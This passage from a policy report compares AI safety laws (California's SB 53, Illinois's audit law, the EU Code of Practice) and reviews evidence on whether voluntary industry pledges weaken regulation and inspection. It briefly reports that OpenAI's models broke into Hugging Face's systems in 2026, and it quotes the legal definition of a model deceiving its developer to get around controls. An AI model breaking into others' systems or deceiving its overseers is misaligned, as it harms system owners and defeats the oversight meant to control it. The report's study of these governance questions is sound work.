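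Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, also sets rules for the auditors' access and for reporting and publishing what they find, according to the synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The White House accord covers none of these. But the audits are a long way off at the current pace of AI development. They begin in 2028, on the same day as the duty to have a framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

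### What California can check

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws already in force. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe the thinking behind it. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, and lets government bodies verify what they claim. (Contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state agency that receives the companies' reports.)

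Under SB 53, officials receive a lot of information from companies but have few ways to verify it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents. The law does not give the office a right to test a model, visit a company or see the full assessment behind a summary. Companies must keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, and the attorney general can investigate a breach, but only after someone suspects one.

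The public sees even less, because the incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report on incidents that combines the details and leaves out the companies' names.

The first serious test of incident reporting under SB 53 went badly. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts, but the law reserves that term for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around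 controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report one of the year's best-known AI safety failures, and outside evaluators could investigate it only because OpenAI agreed.

Employees could help the state find breaches that outsiders cannot see, such as a skipped test. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer outside it who noticed that a safety filter was off would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

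Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it learns of serious incidents. The state has begun to act on evaluation. Two laws signed in 2026 create a system of approved verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

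The resulting recommendations, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards instead of letting companies write the rules. The state would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and could order a shutdown in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether any of this becomes law.

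### The European Code of Practice

The European Union combines binding duties with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

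The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. A signatory with a high-risk model writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company also sends the office a report on each model by the time of release. It must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

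Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the EU AI Act and show by other means that it does.

Signing the Code affects how closely the AI Office looks at a company. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. It also warned that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office would know less about how they were complying. This is an openly stated case of a voluntary commitment reducing checks on the companies that make it. The AI Office can at least use the documents it receives from signatories to check whether they are more careful than other companies.

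Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Unlike SB 53, the Act creates a legal right of access to the models. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, most of the detailed documents go to the regulator, so journalists and campaigners may have less to work with than in California.

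### Did the pledges help the laws or limit them?

Legislative findings are direct evidence that voluntary frameworks contributed to the American laws rather than forestalling them. In SB 53, the California legislature noted that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. New York's legislators used almost the same words. Legislators write findings like these to justify a law, so they may not give every motive. Still, the pledges supplied the content of the law, and companies' uneven implementation of them gave legislators a reason to pass it.

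*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. The company found its own three-month testing interval too rigid within about a year, and a legislature would have taken longer to correct it.

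The less favourable reading is that the frameworks made weak laws look sufficient. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. The California and New York bills fit this pattern. SB 53 left out SB 1047's annual audits, and another California State Assembly analysis described it as "very light-touch". Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill further. New York then dropped its own audit requirement to match California more closely.

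But lobbying might have produced the same result if no company had published a framework. Firms usually oppose audits and large fines, and these accounts don't show any legislator dropping an audit requirement because a company already had a safety policy. Before SB 53 passed, Anthropic had proposed its own law based on published frameworks, which suggests that companies wanted rules close to their existing practice. However, Anthropic's version would have required companies to certify publicly that they were complying, which SB 53 does not.

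The pledges probably made it easier to pass a law, and also made it more likely that companies would write its standards. Illinois started from the same model and added an audit. Under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would judge whether a framework is adequate, as well as whether the company follows it.

The larger danger to external verification is that a weak version of these laws becomes the most that any state can require. OpenAI has endorsed the three-state model as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". If Congress copied California's law and overrode the other states' laws, Illinois's audit requirement could disappear before the first audit took place.

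### Whether vague promises are safer

Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test every three months whether its models can help with biological weapons, and to stop a release if a model exceeds a stated score. Another promises only to consider appropriate safeguards. The first could break the law by running a test a week late, while the second could release a more dangerous model and still comply.

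SB 53 only partly prevents this. A framework has to describe how the company sets and assesses its danger thresholds, so an empty document would not satisfy the law. New York has a stronger requirement, that the description be "in detail". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's new office can make rules, which it might use to define how much detail is enough. But a company can weaken a promise it no longer wants to keep. Both states require it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this deadline would let a company relax a rule on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and tell the public at the end of the month.

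There is little sign so far that frameworks became vaguer because they became enforceable, since companies were already weakening their promises when breaking them carried no legal penalty. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard and OpenAI gave itself room to adjust to careless rivals. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, only eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the employee who led that rewrite had been pushing for it since about the beginning of 2025, months before the law passed.

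Anthropic also separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A company that does this can make cautious promises in the legal document and put more ambitious ones in the voluntary document, where the state may not be able to enforce them. SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary document, because it forbids developers from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk.

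OpenAI's experience is harder to fit to the theory. Its legal document was more specific about loss of control than its voluntary one, and that specificity exposed it to the Midas Project's accusation. The European Code of Practice is probably why the legal document was more specific. OpenAI's framework covers the same four risks that signatories to the Code are supposed to assess, and they are also supposed to define tiers of risk. OpenAI wrote something outsiders could check when a regulator had stated what a framework should contain.

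A better test would be to count the checkable promises in each company's framework before and after January 2026, and compare the changes with those at developers too small for SB 53 to cover. OpenAI's next revision will also be informative. If OpenAI removes the tiers, it will have to publish its reasons.

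## Experiments on whether industry pledges reduce support for regulation

Survey experiments can provide the comparison that the AI record lacks. Researchers randomly choose which respondents read about a pledge, so a clear difference in support for a law between those respondents and the others is probably due to the pledge.

Most of the relevant experiments concern environmental rules, and their results conflict.

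### Programmes that a whole industry joins

Malhotra and colleagues surveyed activists, voters and officials between 2013 and 2016. The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition about climate change. The voters were 1,708 American adults, weighted to match the population. The officials, many of them mayors and council members, were 923 people surveyed in 2015 and another 608 in 2016.

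Respondents answered questions about a few of six issues, including bluefin tuna. On that issue, they first read that tuna populations were very low but that a ban on sales would lead to job losses, and gave their opinion of a ban. The researchers then asked them to suppose that all tuna fishing companies had voluntarily agreed not to fish in 40% of the waters where the tuna live, and asked their opinion of a ban again. For some respondents, the figure was 20%. Everyone considered both this version and one in which only half the companies joined, in random order.

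The table shows how much activists' support for regulation changed, on a scale from 0 to 100, after the first programme they read about. The figures are averages across all six issues and come from the supplement to Malhotra and colleagues' paper.

| | All companies, ambitious programme | All companies, modest programme | Half the companies, ambitious programme | Half the companies, modest programme |
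|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 | −15 | −6 | −4 |
| Petition signers | −20 | −12 | −3 | −1 |

Voters' support for regulation also fell substantially, and it fell further when every company took part. But voters, unlike activists, reacted about equally to modest and ambitious programmes. An industry that only wants to reassure voters therefore has little reason to promise more than the minimum.

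In the 2016 survey of officials, the researchers varied the share of companies that joined. Support for regulation fell by 4 points when half the industry took part, 2 points at 55%, 4 at 75%, 8 at 95% and 14 when every company did. Going from 95% to 100% reduced support more than going from 75% to 95%. The environmental benefit can't easily explain this, because the last 5% of companies would add little to it. Officials may have thought it unfair for a few companies to escape the cost, or may have seen the holdouts as the reason for having a law. If officials think about AI in the same way, the White House accord would reassure them less than a pledge that Microsoft and Amazon had also signed.

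People often change their answer when asked the same question twice, so the results might partly reflect the repetition. Malhotra and colleagues tested this in March 2018 with about 4,000 new participants, using two of the issues, tuna and neonicotinoids (a class of insecticides that can harm bees). Some participants read about a programme without having answered the first question, and a control group read about no programme. The effects were about the same as before.

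The wording of the questions matters more for interpreting the results. Respondents had to assume that the companies would take the steps, so they were judging a programme that worked rather than a promise that a company might break. Even the "modest" tuna programme would have been a large change, since only 2–3% of the world's oceans were then closed to tuna fishing. The laws were also much tougher than the programmes. For cars, the companies would voluntarily reach 40 or 50 miles per gallon, while the law would require 60. If people want a drastic law less once the industry has dealt with part of the problem, that does not necessarily mean they were misled.

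### Why other experiments found no such effect

Dana and Nadler found that support for a law can rise after a corporate announcement. They asked people about legislation that would make practices such as cage-free egg production and sustainable forestry compulsory. They had thought an announcement might either lead people to believe that companies were already solving the problem or persuade them that there was a problem that needed a law. Their results gave some support to the second possibility, but the effect depended on people's politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, summarise what appears to be the same finding as a moderate increase in support, particularly among conservatives.

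The two teams asked about different things, which could explain much of their disagreement. Malhotra and colleagues found their largest effects when an entire industry acted. Dana and Nadler's work grew out of an interest in prominent individual companies. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes what seems to be the same project, gives the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens. When only one company changes, most of the problem remains for a law to address.

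That would explain why support did not fall, but not why it rose. How the law relates to the pledge may matter more. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what a company had already chosen to do. A company that has switched to cage-free eggs has shown the switch is affordable, and a law would now mainly burden its competitors. In the other experiments, the law went well beyond the pledge, so the companies' efforts could look like a reasonable compromise. Conservatives may also be more willing to believe a rule is practical when a business has adopted it than when an activist recommends it.

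Kim and colleagues tried to settle the disagreement with two experiments on more than 2,800 Americans. They publicly registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to search the data later for a striking result. The experiments used real companies' publicity and the kinds of laws that governments were considering.

In one experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste. The researchers also told some of them that the company supported a bill requiring refundable deposits on bottles, and told others that it opposed the bill. Coca-Cola has taken both positions, in different places. The pledges improved people's opinion of the company's morality and credibility, but had no significant effect on their support for the bill. They also didn't make the company noticeably better at persuading people to support or oppose it.

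The other experiment concerned neonicotinoids, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest fall in support for regulation. Kim and colleagues chose it because few people have firm views about insecticides. They described Walmart's efforts to protect bees, added an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and gave all participants arguments against regulation so that they would feel free to oppose it. Support rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared different people, and by about 5 when they compared the same people's answers before and after.

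Two opposing reactions may explain why the effect was small. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was being solved, a belief associated with lower support for regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with higher support. These links are less certain than the overall result, because the researchers assigned people to read about Walmart, not to hold either belief.

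Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide programme and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant. These results seriously weaken the claim that pledges greatly reduce public support for laws. However, Malhotra and colleagues had found substantial effects on the same issue in both 2014 and 2018, so their original result was probably not a fluke of one sample. By the time of the later experiment, people may have heard so many corporate promises that another did little to change their minds.

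Swiss research is also divided. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) found an effect in the direction its title describes. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment, run shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, in which giving people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund did not reduce their political donations or their intention to vote for climate policy, and may have increased both a little. The result was similar in the United Kingdom. A donation costs money, so it is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. But the participants were making a green choice of their own, which may feel quite different from hearing that a company has made one.

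A realistic pledge probably has a small effect on the general public's support for regulation, and could either raise or lower it. The evidence about activists and officials is thinner, but it suggests more clearly that pledges forestall regulation. Kim and colleagues did not study either group, and they note that their experiments cannot show whether pledges lead activists to campaign against companies instead of for laws. Because activists and officials do much of the work of getting laws passed, a fall in their support could matter even if voters did not change their minds.

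### When forestalling harms the public

A pledge that prevents a law can still leave people better off. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett showed how in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), an economic model of companies that regulate themselves to prevent regulation. In the model, people have to spend time and money to organise for a law, and they may fail. If companies voluntarily provide part of what the law would have achieved, the rest may not be worth campaigning for. The companies then face a weaker rule than the law would have set, and the public gets some of the benefit without having to campaign.

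The economists also studied releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. Companies cut their releases more where membership in conservation groups had grown, which fits the idea that the companies respond to a greater threat of regulation.

Suppose an AI safety law would be worth 10 to the public, and campaigning for it takes resources worth 3 and succeeds half the time. A campaign then has an average net benefit of 2 (5 minus 3), so people campaign if there is no pledge.

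The industry then makes a pledge worth 5 to the public and keeps it. A law would now add only another 5. Campaigning for it would bring an average gain of 2.5 at a cost of 3, so people stop. The pledge has prevented the law, but the public gets 5 from it, which is more than it could have expected from campaigning without a pledge.

Suppose instead that people believe the pledge is worth 5 but it is worth only 1. They stop campaigning for the same reason, and get 1. If they had known the truth, they would have kept campaigning, because a law would have added 9, and half of that, 4.5, is more than the campaign's cost of 3. They could then have expected 2.5 in total, 1 from the pledge and 1.5 from the campaign. The harm therefore comes from the false belief. A pledge that everyone knows is weak does not stop the campaign, and it leaves the public slightly better off than no pledge.

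An inspector who revealed the truth would be worth 1.5 to the public in this case, but the more people trust a pledge, the less they will pay for an inspection. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that the pledge is worth 5 and a 20% chance that it is worth 1. On average they expect 4.2, which is enough to stop them from campaigning. An inspection would change what they do only if it exposed a weak pledge, so beforehand it is worth 20% of 1.5, or 0.3.

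The example leaves out how easily a company can change a pledge. A promise worth 5 this year may be worth 1 next year, as Anthropic's revisions of its pause commitment suggest. By then, the campaigners may have moved on to other issues, and restarting the campaign could take more than the original 3. A law can also change, but usually only after a public vote.

In the surveys by Malhotra and colleagues, people had to assume that the companies would act as promised, so their position was most like that of the public when companies keep a pledge. The fall in support is therefore evidence that pledges forestall regulation, but not that they do harm. To show harm, researchers would also have to show that people still wanted less regulation when the companies had broken their promises.

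Punishing companies that break their promises would make false beliefs less common. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts et al., 2022) studies such punishment using a model of an AI race, in which developers can take safety precautions or cut corners to move faster. Developers in the model tend to copy the more successful strategy, so cutting corners can spread even when everyone would be better off without it.

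Han and colleagues modelled races between AI developers and found that punishing every developer that takes risks can backfire when the risks are low and faster progress would benefit society, because the punishment holds back useful work. In their alternative, developers choose whether to promise to act safely, and other developers or an institution punish only those that break the promise. This produced good results for society in all the short races they modelled.

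The model's results support pledges with penalties, but most AI companies have made pledges without them. Penalties also require someone to find out who has broken a pledge. A company that can hide a breach can keep its reputation as a careful developer while avoiding the expense of safety work. Han and colleagues studied how developers behave towards each other, not whether a pledge makes legislators lose interest in a law.

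### Public opinion on AI

No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have shown people an AI company's safety pledge and tested whether they then wanted less regulation. In the closest experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and set national or international rules.

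Participants favoured safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, but government regulation over company self-regulation by only about 3. The preference for government came from participants in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Because no participant read an actual company pledge, the experiment shows general preferences about regulation but cannot show whether a particular promise by OpenAI or Google would change them.

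American polls that ask about the matter directly have found stronger preferences. In a June 2026 poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Two days after the White House accord, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported another poll, in which a vast majority wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. The accord evidently had not removed the demand for binding rules, though some respondents may have answered before they heard of it. A single poll also cannot show whether support might have been even higher without the accord.

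Distrust of AI companies may limit how much their pledges reassure people. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults in which 43% thought that AI companies mainly want to benefit themselves when they propose regulations, and only 9% thought they mainly want to protect the public. But a third had no opinion, and people may judge a company's promise about its own conduct differently from its proposal for a law that would also bind its competitors.

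If pledges do lower support for AI laws, they may do it by making AI seem less dangerous. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey study, found that the link between trusting AI companies and opposing strong regulation disappeared after controlling for how risky people thought AI was. Lundgren and Tallberg also controlled for perceived risk and found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation. But both results are correlations, and people may trust the companies because they already think AI is safe.

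If the findings of the environmental experiments carry over to AI, the effect of pledges would depend on how demanding the law is. Like the laws that Dana and Nadler asked about, SB 53 largely required what many companies already did. Pledges might leave support for such a law unchanged or even raise it. Warner's bill went well beyond what the companies had promised, so it is closer to the laws that Malhotra and colleagues tested, and pledges would be more likely to reduce support for it. This could explain why California and New York left out audits, but so could lobbying.

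Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing some people the text of the September accord, others the same text with a report of a broken pledge, and a third group neither. They could then ask everyone whether they support two bills, one that makes the accord compulsory and one that gives government inspectors a right of access. If support for the inspection bill were lower among those who read only the accord than in the third group, that would be direct evidence that a pledge can weaken demand for outside checks. If the report of a broken pledge restored that support, it would suggest that exposing breaches can reverse the effect.

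Even a clear result would be only indirect evidence of how pledges affect legislation. Three months after the AI Policy Institute found that most voters wanted compulsory review, Ted Cruz blocked Warner's bill on his own. Surveys of officials reach people closer to the decision, but only 9% of those Malhotra and colleagues invited in 2015 completed the survey, and 6% in 2016. Most of them worked in local government, which has little say over frontier AI. The officials also answered privately, without hearing a lobbyist's arguments or receiving a party leader's instructions.

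Experiments also measure how people react to a few sentences minutes after reading them. Outside the experiments, people have heard about AI pledges for more than three years, along with news of AI models hacking and companies weakening their promises. Repetition could make a pledge more reassuring, while news of breaches could make the next one less believable. Malhotra, Dana, Kim and their colleagues also did not ask about inspections. An agency can send fewer inspectors to a company even if the law and public opinion stay the same, and only the agency's own records would show it.

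## Voluntary pollution and workplace safety programmes in the United States

Many American chemical companies and other manufacturers joined voluntary programmes in the 1990s. Government agencies recorded their inspections throughout the decade, so researchers can check whether inspectors visited these companies less often after they joined. Federal law also required manufacturers to report their toxic emissions every year, which lets researchers check whether the companies' emissions justified any lighter treatment.

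### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry, including companies that had nothing to do with it. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

The industry's main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to join. King and Lenox describe how it worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Companies adopted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating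 an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox tested the programme with emissions reports from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. For each year, they predicted a facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

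Companies were more likely to be members if their emissions were higher than predicted, if they were in a dirtier branch of the industry, if they were larger, or if they had well-known names. A company with a well-known name has a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so it may want to lead a clean-up even if others contribute little.

A company with a poor record has other reasons to join. It can learn more from its competitors, because it hasn't yet made the basic improvements. Regulators, litigants and campaigners are also more likely to target it, and membership offers some protection. After an accident, for instance, it can cite the programme as evidence that it took normal care. King and Lenox describe a "smoke screen", in which outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones once both follow the same code.

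Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. This difference was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared members with non-members, but not when they compared each company with itself over time. The second method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

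The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, the programme shifted scrutiny away from members, although they had worse records for their size and sector.

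Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted more thoroughly for companies' choice to join by using companies with several plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so a change at the Louisiana plant is more likely to be due to the programme. This reasoning fails if Dow can cheaply copy the New Jersey improvements in Louisiana, a possibility the researchers tested for.

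An early version of the study found that members' plants cut their pollution per unit of output no more than comparable non-member plants did, and in some calculations did worse. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The size of the increase evidently depends on the method, but neither version found that members did better on average.

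The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an effect less than a quarter as large. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because, as Bhopal had shown, one accident could damage them all.

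### What outside certification changed

The industry responded to its critics in 2002 by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member of Responsible Care needed third-party certification.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' emissions with those of other plants before and after this change. Across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, they found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.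 These results don't rule out a small improvement, but they are disappointing for anyone who expects certification to make a weak pledge effective. That includes King, who later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

One likely reason is that a certifier checks a company against the programme's standard. If the standard requires a system for managing pollution but no particular reduction, a plant can pass without cutting its emissions. The audits that AI companies promised in the White House accord could have the same weakness. Certifiers may also be lenient with the companies that pay them, as auditors were in an experiment in Gujarat.

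King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute twice gave the federal nuclear regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator then inspected for itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Self-regulation led to more outside checking in these cases, but this needed a regulator with the power to act on the industry's findings.

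### Fewer planned inspections for Responsible Care members

Responsible Care also seems to have affected government inspectors. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, examined inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. They looked especially at planned inspections, because these are the only ones that a plant's current performance does not trigger. OSHA has more choice about where to conduct them than it does with inspections that follow an accident or complaint.

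Members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and those inspections may have been more lenient. Members were no less likely to be inspected overall, because unplanned visits continued. But planned inspections are more stringent than unplanned ones, so members still received significantly less attention from OSHA. *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2016), an earlier version of the study, also adjusted for the possibility that companies had joined because OSHA was already inspecting them.

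This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary programme can reduce external verification, and the industry ran this programme itself. If membership prevented accidents, OSHA's inspectors had good reason to spend their time elsewhere, so the evidence does not show that OSHA made a mistake. The same reasoning would not have justified fewer pollution inspections.

### The 33/50 programme

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its first formal programme of voluntary pollution cuts in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Those that joined had produced 58.8% of the releases in 1990.

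Companies that joined had to file a plan to reduce their emissions but were free to abandon it. The EPA called the programme "enforcement neutral" and promised not to treat participants more leniently or scrutinise other companies more closely.

In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) tested that promise by following 319 manufacturing companies and 1,257 of their facilities from 1989 to 1995. They used records of federal and state inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act. Enforcement actions range from a notice of violation to criminal charges.

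Before they joined, participants averaged 13.5 inspections per company in 1989 and 1990, against 2.6 for companies that stayed out. Much of this gap reflects size, since participants had about seven times as many employees. But after allowing for size, emissions and other differences, a company that had recently faced an enforcement action was still about 12 percentage points more likely to join. The companies with the most to gain from lighter inspection were therefore the most likely to volunteer.

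A simple comparison of emissions would be misleading, because participants might have cut their pollution anyway. To address this, Innes and Sam first estimated how likely each company was to join, given its size, industry, emissions and enforcement history. They then added a term to their analysis of pollution to represent the part of the decision to join that these facts could not explain. If some hidden trait, such as a new management team, led a company both to join and to pollute less, the term should absorb its effect. The term mattered, so such hidden differences probably existed.

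After this correction, Innes and Sam estimated that the programme had reduced participants' emissions by more than 45% of their 1990 level. Between 70% and 85% of the effect came in 1992, the first full year.

Inspections fell later, with the share of participants' facilities inspected in a typical year going from 32% before the programme to 30% during it, while the share for other companies rose from 25% to 28%. Participants were still slightly more likely to be inspected, but they were larger and dirtier. After adjusting for those differences, Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 participation had reduced a facility's chance of an inspection in a given year by 26%. In a second model, which counted repeat visits, the estimated reduction in inspections was 37%. The chance of an enforcement action was 44% lower by 1995, although the estimates for 1993 and 1994 were smaller and not statistically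 significant.

The researchers tested the inspection and enforcement data for the hidden differences they had found in the pollution data. They saw no statistical sign of them, so they made no correction. This leaves some room for doubt, because a company that joined after an unusually heavy run of inspections might have had fewer afterwards anyway. But the decline began only in 1993, later than this explanation would suggest.

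Innes and Sam conclude that regulators were quietly rewarding participants, despite the EPA's official position. The records cannot show what officials intended, and state agencies may have been responsible for part of the change. Inspectors may instead have considered companies with plans to cut emissions a lower priority. In either case, companies that made an unenforceable promise received fewer inspections for compliance with binding law.

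Whether this served the public depends on how much the programme reduced pollution, which other researchers dispute. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon had put the programme's effect at less than 19%. Vidovic and Khanna found no effect once they accounted for changes over time that affected all companies. Innes and Sam also accounted for such changes, using a wider range of manufacturers. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) review the dispute and describe researchers on each side as arguing "with equal conviction", though Vidovic and Khanna had taken part in it. If the programme did cut pollution by nearly half, inspectors could reasonably go elsewhere, but if it had no effect, participants got lighter treatment without reducing their pollution in return.

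Innes and Sam also found that facilities in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had fewer inspections but more enforcement actions. They suggest that regulators relied on local campaigners to keep companies compliant, and that campaigners reported violations or pressed officials to act. One kind of outside check can apparently replace another without weakening enforcement, at least where campaigners can see what a factory is doing.

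### Programmes that offered lighter inspection as a reward

In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set up the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) to recognise workplaces with exemplary safety, and in return it openly exempts those workplaces from routine inspections. By 2009 the VPP covered more than 2,200 sites and 800,000 workers, according to EHS Today, a trade magazine.

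The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). It examined the VPP files of 30 sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. After a death at a VPP site, OSHA's regional VPP staff can review the site's safety systems and decide whether it should stay in the programme. The GAO found no record in any of the 30 files that they had done so.

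OSHA's inspection files for the same sites showed that some had violations related to the deaths, and one had seven serious violations. Some sites had stayed in the VPP although they no longer met the definition of an exemplary workplace. OSHA's national office did not review regional decisions in a way that would have caught this.

Deaths at 30 of more than 2,200 sites over more than five years do not show that VPP sites were more dangerous than others. OSHA was also still inspecting some of them, since its inspectors had recorded the violations. But the agency had given VPP sites an exemption because it judged them exemplary, and some kept it after OSHA's own inspectors found that they were not.

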